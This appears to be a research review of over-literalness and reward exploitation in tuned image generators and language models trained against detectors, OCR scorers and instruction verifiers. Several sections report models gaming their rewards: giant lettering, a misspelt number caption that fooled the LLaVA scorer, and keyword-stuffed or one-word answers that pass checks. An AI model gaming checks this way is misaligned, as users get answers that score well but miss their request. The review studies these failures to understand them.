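VQAScore, which none of the runs trained on, did not rise consistently under any reward. But on a separate benchmark with its own fine-tuned judges, the 1B model's score for matching the prompt rose from 0.506 to 0.537 with Grounding DINO and 0.542 with ORM, and barely changed with HPSv2 (0.507). So Grounding DINO and ORM may have improved prompt following, but by less than their own scores suggested.

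Models trained on Grounding DINO or ORM also drew simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre, and their pictures were less varied and less realistic. The detector reward helps explain why. *T2I-R1* (2025), whose training prompts Hong and colleagues reused, describes one version. A language model lists the objects in each prompt, and the reward is mainly the share of them that the detector finds, with extra rules for number and position. A bird in the middle of an empty background is easier to detect than one half hidden by leaves, and drawing the leaves doesn't raise the reward unless the prompt mentions them.

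This is a shift towards the things a prompt names, as the hypothesis predicts. But someone who asks for "a photo of a bird above a scissors" wants both objects, so including them is not a mistake.

A reward for showing objects can also improve details that it doesn't check, such as colour. *T2I-R1* reports that tuning Janus-Pro-7B on the detector alone raised its score for matching colours to objects from 0.636 to 0.742. The paper attributes the gain to objects appearing more often, since an object has to be in the image to have the right colour.

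The researchers also tested a scorer that used a separate question to check each object ("a red dog?"). Tuning on it alone gave the best result of any reward on complex prompts (0.405, up from 0.356), but people rated the visual quality of the resulting pictures at 0.218, compared with 2.063 for the mixture of rewards the researchers finally chose.

### Distorted pictures and ArtifactReward

Under all four rewards, Hong and colleagues found pictures with warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. They collected 202 pairs, each with a clean and a distorted picture for the same prompt, and checked which picture each scorer rated higher. Grounding DINO, a detector that gives full credit for a racket it recognises even if the racket is warped, gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. ORM did so in 149. HPSv2 never gave a tie, but it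 rated the clean picture higher in only 108 pairs.

Their remedy, *ArtifactReward*, asks the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts:

ArtifactReward = P("no") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

The researchers optimised the wording of the question automatically. The procedure starts with a plain question, uses labelled pictures that the model misjudged to generate new wordings, and keeps those that best separate clean from distorted pictures. The finished scorer scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs.

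Adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards made distortions less common. Tuning the 1B model on the original four rewards barely changed its score on a separate test of how faithfully pictures depict things (0.76 before and 0.76 to 0.78 after). With ArtifactReward added, the score rose to between 0.88 and 0.93.

### Prompts that need an inference

The strongest result against the hypothesis comes from *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests more than whether a picture shows the things named in its prompt. Its 1,000 prompts require knowledge of culture, time and place, or natural science. For example, the picture for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes. The prompt doesn't mention mooncakes, so a detector that checks only for named objects would not look for them. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o rated each picture's realism,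 aesthetic quality and *consistency*, meaning how well it matched the prompt's intended meaning.

If tuning had made Janus-Pro follow the words of a prompt at the expense of its meaning, consistency should have fallen. The table shows how consistency changed with and without ArtifactReward.

| Reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 0.242 | – | 0.434 | – |
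| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.416 | 0.426 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.315 | 0.445 | 0.447 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.334 | 0.442 | 0.467 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.334 | 0.478 | 0.478 |

In the 1B model, consistency rose by a fifth with the detector and by a third with ORM. These gains are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the hypothesis, that rewarding a generator for showing what is named in a prompt makes it worse at everything left implicit.

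However, consistency may have risen because the 1B model got better at drawing, so that a judge could recognise its mooncakes, and not because these rewards taught it to make inferences. GPT-4o rated its pictures as more realistic after tuning on any of the four rewards (0.41 to 0.48, up from 0.36). ArtifactReward doesn't depend on the prompt, yet adding it raised consistency in seven of the eight comparisons. HPSv2 also raised consistency slightly more than the detector did, even though training on it lowered both of the matching scores that Hong and colleagues tracked.

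The 7B model was already better at generating images, and it gained much less. The changes with the detector and ORM were only about 0.01, which could be chance, and HPSv2 lowered consistency by 0.018. Only the mixture of HPSv2 and the detector produced a substantial gain.

*T2I-R1* suggests another way for a model to improve on these prompts. Its method trains Janus-Pro-7B to write a plan for the picture before drawing it, and the plan can name the mooncakes that the prompt leaves out. Most of the improvement on WISE's cultural prompts depended on this plan. Tuning with the same rewards raised the score from 0.30 to 0.35 without the plan and to 0.56 with it. The size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers run the test. In *T2I-R1*, the full method raised the model's overall WISE score from 0.35 to 0.54, but when Hong and colleagues tested the method on the same model, the score rose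 only from 0.47 to 0.52.

WISE also tests a different skill from the figurative prompts in the last section. The festival prompt requires the generator to add mooncakes without being told to, whereas the island simile requires it to leave out a dragon that the prompt mentions. A generator could improve at the first skill while getting worse at the second. Taking the words literally also helps on some WISE prompts. One asks for "An iconic bridge, known for its red hue" over a famous bay in San Francisco, and a generator that simply draws a red bridge over a bay gets most of the picture right.

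### Lettering that took over the picture

In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer case of tuning that gave too much weight to some of a prompt's words. They tuned FLUX.1-dev on prompts that ask for particular text in the picture. One prompt describes an invitation card with faint symbols, a dark border and gold lettering that reads "we meet never". The reward depended only on whether the lettering was right, as checked by an *optical character recognition* (OCR) program, which reads the text in a picture.

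The researchers who developed GDRO compared it with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. Flow-GRPO scores new pictures throughout training. In GDRO, the original generator draws a fixed set of 16 pictures per prompt in advance, and training tunes the generator towards the ones with higher scores.

With Flow-GRPO, the lettering grew until it dominated many of the pictures. One map became a giant banner with no map features left. The OCR program reads large, upright letters easily, but it gave only half the full score to slanted lettering that people could see was correct.

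The researchers then showed 21 people 20 sets of four pictures, one from each version of the generator, and asked them to pick the best. The remaining votes in each column were ties.

| Version | OCR score | Best match to the prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.58 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier in training | 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later in training | 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% |
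| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% |

When people judged only the accuracy of the text, 82.6% of their votes were ties between the tuned versions. The last rise in the OCR score, from 0.87 to 0.95, therefore made little visible difference to the text, but the pictures matched the rest of the prompt less well. UnifiedReward's rating of how well the pictures matched their prompts rose from 3.26 to 3.29 out of 5, then fell to 3.12.

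This fits the definition of over-literalness quite well. But the quoted words did belong in the picture, so the generator overemphasized them rather than misreading a figure of speech. The reward was also designed to ignore the rest of the prompt, so this is weaker evidence about scorers that assess a whole prompt. The researchers ran Flow-GRPO as a rival to their own method, using the smallest groups and batches that worked, so other settings might have done less damage.

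GDRO reached the same OCR score of 0.87 without losing votes, which shows that the harm from tuning doesn't depend only on the reward's bias. One likely reason is that GDRO learned only from the untuned generator's pictures, few of which would have had giant lettering to reward. But when the researchers weakened its penalty for drifting from the original generator, the OCR score climbed quickly and picture quality soon collapsed.

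They also tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on GenEval, the detector-based scorer. The GenEval score rose from 0.62 to 0.89, but the pictures lost detail and came to look almost like flat drawings. GenEval prompts usually begin with "a photo of", so the generator became more literal about the words the scorer checked and less literal about "photo", which the scorer ignored.

### Writing "six" above eight turtles

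In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, using the multimodal model LLaVA to help score the pictures. The result of this early experiment was even more literal, as the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

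LLaVA could mistake written words for the things they name, so the misspelt caption earned the image credit that its turtles didn't. The generator put a conspicuous word from the prompt into the picture but didn't show what the word meant. The researchers present this as an example of what can go wrong and don't report how often it happened. Multimodal scorers have also improved greatly since 2023.

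In another experiment, they tuned the generator on prompts about 45 animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. The pictures came to match their prompts much better, and the improvement spread to new animals, everyday objects and a new activity, taking an exam.

Before tuning, the generator could not draw "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because there would have been no successes to reward, but the generator learned to draw it from its successes on other prompts. An over-literal habit could spread the same way, even to prompts for which the generator had never drawn the literal picture, but the researchers didn't test this.

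### People, cartoons and bright colours

Tuning also produced faults unrelated to the words of the prompt. In Black and colleagues' experiment with animals and activities, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons. The researchers suggest that cartoons more often show animals doing human things, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. According to the project page for *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, the pictures eventually lost all meaningful content under every reward the researchers tried, so they had to pick out by hand the last version of the generator before the decline.

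Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, found that by step 780, late in training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had begun to add people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any. The reward model tended to give higher scores to pictures with people. The generator also drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't ask for realism. Liu and colleagues add that their reward model scores an attractive picture with small departures from the prompt higher than a plainer one that follows it strictly. This is nearly the opposite of a bias towards the prompt's words, and tuning on such a reward model could make a generator follow them less closely.

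Hong and colleagues' HPSv2 runs produced oversaturated colours, as Wang and colleagues had already found with FLUX.1-dev in *Pref-GRPO*. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, offer a partial explanation of how a generator can raise its HPSv2 score without making better pictures. They measured

sharpness = score of a picture − lowest score after a tiny change to the picture

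and averaged this over many pictures while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. When sharpness was higher, ratings from two scorers that took no part in the training tended to be lower (a correlation of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). If an almost invisible change can remove much of a picture's score, that part of the score probably didn't reflect anything a person would value. Their training method adjusts the generator directly along the scorer's gradient, the direction of change that raises the score fastest, so it may exploit such weaknesses more readily than GRPO does.

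These faults make over-literalness harder to test. If a model asked for an empty street draws a person, that is evidence of a bias towards words only if the prompt mentions people, as in "a street with no people".

### The missing comparison

The main gap in the evidence on images is that none of these studies reports how often a generator draws figures of speech literally before and after tuning. The experiments with lettering and turtles show that tuning can make a generator exploit a scorer that responds mainly to particular words, but the prompts in both cases were meant literally.

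Negation would be easier to study, because suitable benchmarks already exist. *T2I-R1* tests its generator on GenAI-Bench, which includes negated prompts, and *Pref-GRPO* introduces a benchmark that covers negation as one of 27 narrower skills. The comparison would have to use the scores for negated prompts alone. In *Pref-GRPO*, tuning with the pairwise judge gave a score about 12 points higher than tuning on UnifiedReward's scores for prompts that involve logical relations such as cause or contrast. This suggests that the choice of judge matters for prompts with more complex meanings.

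Hong and colleagues' runs would be a good starting point for studying figurative prompts, because their rewards lead to different predictions. HPSv2 scored the over-realized picture higher in about two-thirds of Huang and colleagues' pairs, so a generator trained on it should draw more unwanted dragons if the hypothesis is right. With Grounding DINO, the outcome should depend on whether the language model that lists the objects in each training prompt includes the dragon.

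## Language models trained on automatic instruction checks

When researchers rewarded an image generator only for accurate lettering, the lettering dominated the picture. Developers train many language models on similarly narrow rewards from automatic verifiers, which check for things like required words or the number of paragraphs. Two research teams tested models before and after this training and found that the trained models met more of the stated conditions but usually answered the request itself less well.

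### How a program checks an instruction

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *IFEval*, a benchmark that tests requirements a program can check, such as word count, rather than ones judges can disagree about, such as a funny tone. It has 25 templates for these requirements, or *constraints*. Three of them tell the model to include certain words, to use a word a set number of times or to leave certain words out. Others cover length, language, capital letters, punctuation and layout. The researchers attached one to three constraints to each request, used a language model to filter out illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, then edited the prompts by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

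Each template has its own checking function. If the constraint is to include "rock" and "team", the function searches the response for both words and returns true or false. The result is the same whether the words appear in a farewell message or on their own.

*Strict* scoring applies the function to the response as written. *Loose* scoring also applies it to seven altered versions, which leave out the first line, the last line, the asterisks used for bold type, or some combination of these. The response passes if any version does. This keeps a correct answer from failing because it opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that exceeds a word limit if removing a line brings it under the limit.

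By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates. They built *IFBench*, a benchmark of 300 prompts, by writing 58 new constraints and attaching most of them to real users' requests. Some constraints are peculiar, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet or requiring two statements for every question. Annotators checked that each constraint was compatible with its request. Leading models of the time, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

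### The check as a training reward

A function that scores a finished model can also score a model in training. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an early version of this training, in which a response earned 10 points if it met the constraint and 0 otherwise. Pyatkin and colleagues extended the method to several constraints at once and called it *IF-RLVR* (instruction following with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards). They took requests from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and attached up to six constraints to each. The constraints came from IFEval and from 29 new training templates kept separate from IFBench. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

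In the version that Yoon and colleagues studied, the reward is the share of constraints that the response meets:

r(c, y) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here c is the set of n constraints and y is the response. Each v is 1 if the response meets its constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The formula does not include the request.

Suppose a prompt asks for a farewell message for Dana and adds four constraints. Of eight responses, seven are thoughtful messages that meet two of the constraints, and one is a bare list of words that meets all four. The messages each score 0.5 and the list scores 1. GRPO gives the list an advantage of 2.65 and each message an advantage of −0.38, so training pushes the model towards the list.

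Developers still use this reward. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,400 training steps on such data, with partial credit for each constraint met. According to the report, fixed rules are preferable to a learned reward model because they avoid reward hacking on long chains of reasoning. An empty claim of compliance can earn credit from a rubric grader but not from a program that counts words. However, the program prevents such gaming only in the part of the answer that it checks.

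### Higher scores and less useful answers

Pyatkin and colleagues applied IF-RLVR to the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, starting from the version saved after DPO.

| Test | After DPO | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFEval, keyword constraints only | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
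| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare a model's answers to general requests with a reference model's answers. The trained model's score fell by more than a third, while its mathematics and general knowledge declined only slightly, so a general loss of ability can't explain most of the drop.

The improvement on IFBench shows that the habit spread to constraints that were not in the training data. This is some evidence for the transfer link, but only from one kind of constraint to another. The spread was also uneven. Leaving formatting or capital-letter templates out of the training data barely affected the IFEval score, but leaving out keyword or length templates lowered it noticeably. Scores were also lower when the numbers in training differed from those in the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test.

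Training on instruction checks doesn't always cause this damage. The final verifier stage for the released Tülu 3 model mixed instruction checks with mathematics problems. The developers penalized drift with a β of 0.05 and chose a version from before the end of the run. That stage raised the IFEval score by only 1.3 points, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 33.5 to 34.5.

### The flower-shop question

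Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of how strong optimisation can affect an answer. In the prompt, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more for every 1 yuan it cuts from the price. The user asks which price cut would maximise the daily profit. The prompt also requires the answer to have at least 972 words and at least six highlighted passages, to use the word "interview" at least five times, and to include the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder".

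The best cut is 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The model's output repeats the five required words in bold, over and over, and contains no calculation. Each bold word counts as a highlighted passage, so a long enough string of them meets every constraint. The prompt is contrived, but it is clear enough that the answer should solve the problem and include the odd words somewhere. The researchers offer this output as an illustration and don't report how often such answers occur.

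*Tulu 3* contains earlier examples, from training on IFEval's templates. With a β of 0.01, which let the model drift far, the sample outputs were meaningless. With a β of 0.1, most were sensible. Asked for the length of a pen and told to use the word "timberlike", the model estimated 15 to 20 centimetres and added that a pen's material might be timberlike. But when the prompt required five paragraphs, the answer was just the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5". In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only against checking scripts took shortcuts like this on up to 66% of prompts designed to elicit them.

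### DPO on pairs chosen by the verifier

A verifier can also supply preferences for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses to each prompt from five existing models and paired a response that met all of the prompt's constraints with one that failed at least one. They then trained Tülu 3 on the same prompts with either DPO or GRPO.

| Starting version | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
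| After supervised fine-tuning | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| After DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| After DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO did better than DPO from both starting points, with a much larger lead on IFEval than on IFBench. A second round of DPO doesn't seem to have improved the IFEval score at all, since the starting version had scored 81.1 in the researchers' other tests.

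They did not measure response quality in this comparison, so it can't show whether DPO avoids the damage. DPO might do less damage because the preferred responses came from capable general-purpose models, which would seldom answer a question with a list of keywords. DPO learns only from the responses in its pairs, whereas GRPO can reward a keyword list whenever the model writes one. But a pair chosen this way still favours the response that meets the constraints, even if the other answers the request better.

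*Tulu 3* reports a similarly weak effect. Adding pairs whose preferred response had passed the checks raised IFEval by about one point and slightly lowered the average over all tests. Another set of pairs raised IFEval significantly with little harm to the average. To make these pairs, the developers had GPT-4o remove one constraint from a prompt, then used a response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected answer to the original. The results therefore depend on how developers build the pairs as well as on which algorithm they choose.

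### The same trade-off in other models

Yoon and colleagues repeated IF-RLVR in five settings. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO. The training data contained 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. On IFBench, the average share of prompts whose constraints the models satisfied rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. The average quality of their responses, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated out of 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with declines in all five settings.

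The researchers also tested three pairs of released models from the openly documented OLMo 3 family. Each pair has a version saved after DPO and the matching version saved after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers.

The developers' own results in *Olmo 3* (2025) make it possible to follow the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model through each stage:

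| Stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

DPO, which used pairs of better and worse responses, improved the model's answers to general requests but slightly reduced its obedience to constraints. The reinforcement learning that followed had the opposite effects, which grew as training continued. By the end, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score had fallen back to its level before DPO.

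The 7-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this pattern. Reinforcement learning raised its IFEval score from 75.9 to 88.2 and its AlpacaEval 2 score slightly, from 50.6 to 52.1. For both models, reinforcement learning combined instruction checks with mathematics, code and general conversation, so these results can't isolate the effect of the checks. Yoon and colleagues' own runs are better evidence of that effect because they used only instruction checks for training.

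Leading commercial and open models show a related pattern, as in DeepSeek V4 Pro's five-number reply. The tested models that satisfied the most constraints also tended to lose the most quality when the researchers added a constraint. Nobody can tell how much of this came from training on verifiers without earlier versions of these models to compare. But developers have an incentive to accept the loss in quality, because the evaluation company Artificial Analysis rates instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score.

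### Where the trained models got worse

The 45 comparisons on other benchmarks, of which IF-RLVR won only 14, become more informative when broken down. Six of the 14 wins came from a single setting, the larger Qwen3 model with written reasoning. One of the benchmarks, *ComplexBench*, separates four kinds of requirement. Averaged over the five settings, accuracy changed as follows:

| Requirement | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
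|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 53.4 | 56.0 |
| Word use | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Meaning | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Usefulness and factual accuracy | 57.7 | 51.4 |

Format and length, which are closest to what the training checked, improved in four of the five settings. The other three categories got worse in every setting. The decline in word use is surprising because the training data contained many keyword constraints. Apparently, training on including required words did not make the models better at meeting requirements about words in general.

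### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain the loss of quality. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. An ideal model would favour responses with a high probability given both the request and the constraints:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response is best. Taking logarithms of the rest gives

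log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is high if the response satisfies the constraints, which the verifier measures. The second term is high if the response would be a likely answer to the request without the constraints, but the reward doesn't include this term.

Suppose a prompt asks for a farewell message for Dana that uses "rock" three times. The response "rock rock rock" gets a perfect score on the first term. But it is an extremely unlikely answer to a request for a farewell message, so the second term would rule it out if the reward included that term.

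The researchers measured the missing term as the probability the untrained model assigned to each response, given only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 for responses generated before training to −5.91 for those generated afterwards, which means the probability of a typical token fell from about 22% to 0.3%. The average response also shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

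The penalty for drifting from the original model should replace part of the missing term, since the original model takes the request into account. But the penalty's weight, β, was only 0.001 in these runs. When the researchers raised it to 0.05, quality stayed at its original 3.98, but the penalty prevented nearly all of the learning. Constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

Bayes' rule explains why nothing in the reward protects quality, but not why quality falls. The same reward would improve answers if writing a fuller one were the easiest way to satisfy a constraint. The results for different constraints suggest that writing less can be easier. The original models struggled most with constraints on individual words, such as a limit on how often any word may recur. Training improved compliance most on these constraints, but it also lowered quality most and made responses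 much shorter. A very short response contains fewer words that could break such a rule.

The probability of a response is also an imperfect measure of its quality. When Yoon and colleagues simply added the probability to the reward, Qwen3-1.7B produced long, repetitive text, and its quality score fell to 1.91.

### Are the constraints themselves to blame?

Following the prompt may itself lower the quality of a response. A summary whose words must start with successive letters of the alphabet will probably be worse than one without that restriction. In both studies, the judge also rated each response against the request with the constraint removed, which adds to the problem. One IFBench constraint is "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests", and a judge that doesn't know about it should give a very low mark to a response that obeys it perfectly. The judge's instructions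 also reward depth, which penalises brief answers even when the prompt required them.

Testing the same model on the same prompts before and after training partly answers this objection, because an awkward prompt or a harsh judge lowers both versions' scores. But the original models satisfied the constraints on only about 27% of prompts, so they usually avoided the drop in score that comes from following them. The trained models followed the constraints more often, so their scores dropped for this reason more often.

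Yoon and colleagues therefore looked separately at prompts where a model satisfied the constraints both before and after training. Quality still fell by 1.26 points on average, a drop that is hard to attribute to satisfying the constraints, since the model already did so before training. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model failed the constraints before training and satisfied them afterwards.

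In one example, a user asked what a piece of code does and added that no word could appear more than five times. Before IF-RLVR training, Qwen3-1.7B gave a short, clear explanation that met the limit and scored 7 for quality. After training, its entire answer was "config", which also met the limit but scored 1.

In another example, the user wants definitions of four musical terms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model defined all four but ignored the marker, while the trained model used the marker but listed the terms without defining them. A model trained with CALIF, the researchers' modified reward, used the marker and defined the terms. Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and kept quality at 4.59, so at least part of the improvement doesn't require worse answers.

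Strange constraints are also unlikely to explain the AlpacaEval 2 result, because its prompts are mostly ordinary requests and the judge receives the whole prompt. The rubric benchmarks also avoid the second half of the objection, because their criteria cover both the constraints and the content.

But these comparisons don't show how much of the loss was avoidable. CALIF satisfied fewer constraints than IF-RLVR, and IF-RLVR's additional gains might require some loss of quality. Even where both versions passed, the original model may have passed partly by luck, while the trained model may have learned a more reliable way to pass that also made its answers thinner. All the quality ratings came from language models and may differ from people's. A program added the constraints to the training prompts, so no actual user can say whether a thin answer that meets the constraint is better than a full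 one that doesn't.

### Constraints and conspicuous words

These experiments are good evidence for the policy link in one setting. A reward that checks only the constraints in a request can train a model to give them too much weight. The experiments don't show that the model gives too much weight to salient words in general.

The conspicuous words in the flower-shop output were explicit requirements. The answer had to contain "shoulder", and the model's mistake was to neglect the mathematics. Dana's card is different because nobody asked for a rock, and the model has to interpret the word as a description of her. A model could become rigid about explicit requirements and still interpret the idiom correctly.

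The short answers are ambiguous in a similar way. They could look like a habit of echoing conspicuous words, because "config" and the four musical terms all came from the users' requests, but the verifier did not reward the echoing. It would have accepted almost any other single word in place of "config", and any other list with the right marker.

Some of the training discourages echoing words from the prompt. IFEval includes constraints that forbid particular words, and one of Pyatkin and colleagues' training templates chooses the forbidden word from the prompt itself. If a prompt asked for a tribute to Dana, "the rock of our team", and told the model not to write "rock", any response that repeated the word would get no credit from this verifier. CLIPScore and PickScore provide no such correction because they largely fail to register negation.

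Neither study tested figures of speech or distracting details like the distance to the car wash. The same training might make a model more literal about them, perhaps by teaching it to treat every specific word as a requirement. It might also have no effect, or teach the model to tell which words state requirements and which only describe something.

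## Conspicuous words in tuned language models

Training against a verifier teaches a model to satisfy the user's stated requirements. The hypothesis also covers words that aren't requirements, such as "rock" on Dana's card or a passing mention of somebody's favourite colour. Researchers have measured how strongly such words influence language models, and one team compared several models before and after tuning. The companies behind the leading models have also described recent versions as literal, though in a somewhat different sense.

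### "He likes yellow"

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave language models short texts to complete. After "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o wrote "school bus driver". American school buses are yellow, but liking yellow has almost no bearing on a man's job. The researchers called this *semantic leakage*, in which the meaning of a word in the prompt unduly influences the output. In other examples, a man who likes koalas has eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food, and a doctor's favourite song is "Stayin' Alive".

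Some of the prompts contain idioms, which makes them more like the retirement card example. In one, a woman gets cold feet when it is her turn to speak, then stays home the next day because of an injury. GPT-4o said she had injured her ankle. In another, a woman gives a man the green light for a project, and he later posts invitations. GPT-3.5 made the envelopes bright green.

One such answer proves little, since plenty of people hurt their ankles. The researchers therefore matched each of their 109 *test prompts* with a *control prompt* that leaves out the suspect word or phrase, which they call the *concept*. For the first example, the control is just "He works as a". They then compared the two answers:

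Leak-Rate = share of pairs in which the test answer is closer in meaning to the concept than the control answer is

If the control answer is "teacher" and the test answer is "school bus driver", the test answer is closer to "yellow" and the pair raises the Leak-Rate. A tie counts as half. If a model ignored the concept, its test answer would be closer only by chance, so its Leak-Rate would be about 50%.

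If the concept affects 40% of the answers and the other 60% split evenly, the Leak-Rate is 40 plus half of 60, or 70%. A Leak-Rate of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the answers leaked.

Leakage also differs somewhat from over-literalness, because Leak-Rate measures how strongly a word influences the answer, whether or not that does any harm. Someone who types "He works as a" has no particular job in mind, so "school bus driver" can't miss the intent the way a boulder card does. The idiom prompts come closest to testing for harm, but the published rates combine them with the other prompts.

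### Five models before and after tuning

All 13 models in the study leaked. Ten were Llama models from Meta, in five pairs of a base version and a tuned one. The table gives their Leak-Rates by two automatic measures of similarity.

| Model | BERTScore, base | BERTScore, tuned | OpenAI embeddings, base | OpenAI embeddings, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 | 71.5 | 73.6 | 78.4 |
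| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 77.3 |

The tuned version leaked more in every pair, and a third measure gave the same result. By BERTScore, the difference was statistically significant for every pair except Llama 2 13B. These results match the hypothesis, and they come from ordinary chat models rather than models heavily optimized for a single narrow reward. But most of the distance from 50% was already present in the base models, and tuning added between 1 and 9 points.

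Gonen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that tuning favours answers that seem to contain more information. A rater or reward model might prefer "school bus driver" to "teacher" because it is less generic. If this explanation is right, the bias is towards specific detail in the answer, and the conspicuous word matters only as an easy source of that detail. A bonus for repeating the prompt, such as the weak one that Shinoda and colleagues measured in reward models, would not explain "school bus driver", which repeats nothing from the prompt.

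The comparison between the base and tuned versions also can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because Meta used supervised fine-tuning as well, and either could have raised the rate.

How the researchers measured leakage could also explain part of the difference. They averaged over four *temperatures*, settings that control how randomly a model chooses its tokens, and the Llama models leaked most at the least random setting. At the highest temperature, 1.5, a model's text can become incoherent, and incoherent text is related to "yellow" only by chance. If the base models became incoherent more often than the tuned ones, their averages would have moved closer to 50% even if both kinds of model treated the concept the same way.

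Tuned models may also talk about the prompt instead of completing it. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash restated the prompt or commented on it in about a third of its responses, for example by saying "This is a trick question!" and then mentioning horses. A reply that mentions horses is close in meaning to "horses" whether or not anything has leaked. They solved the problem with a stricter instruction. In the 2024 study, the researchers deleted repeated prompts from the output but accept that partial repetitions may have added some noise.

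Human judgements would help settle how much of the difference is real. Two annotators compared test and control answers from two of the tuned models. For Llama 3 70B, their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7, while the automatic measures gave between 71.2 and 77.3. The annotators judged no base models, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice the effect of tuning.

GPT-4 leaked less than the older GPT-3.5 on all three measures, while the newer GPT-4o leaked more than both on two of them. Leakage therefore did not rise steadily across these three tuned models.

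### When the word belongs to someone else

Leakage may happen because the model builds a coherent picture of a person and takes its inferences slightly too far. A man who loves yellow, for example, might enjoy driving a yellow bus. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation with prompts that state one person's tastes and then turn to someone else. One was "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", which contains no information about Michael's tastes.

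The test covered nine models and 246 concepts. Every model's Leak-Rate stayed above 50% when the names differed, and four of the nine leaked more than they did when both sentences were about the same person. So a concept can leak just by being in the prompt, even if it describes someone else.

That rules out the picture-building explanation, but not a more general one. Writers seldom put two unrelated sentences side by side, so a reader who reads about Henry's koalas just before Michael's favourite food may well expect a connection, and a model trained to predict text would learn to expect one too. Gonen and colleagues liken leakage to *priming*, in which a word that people have just seen influences their response to the next one, but they leave a proper comparison with people to later work. Until someone asks people to complete the same sentences, it is hard to tell how much of the leakage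 is a fault.

Four of the nine models were base models, and another four were their tuned versions. The tuned models' prompts added the words "Complete the sentence:", so a difference within a pair could come from the prompt as well as from tuning.

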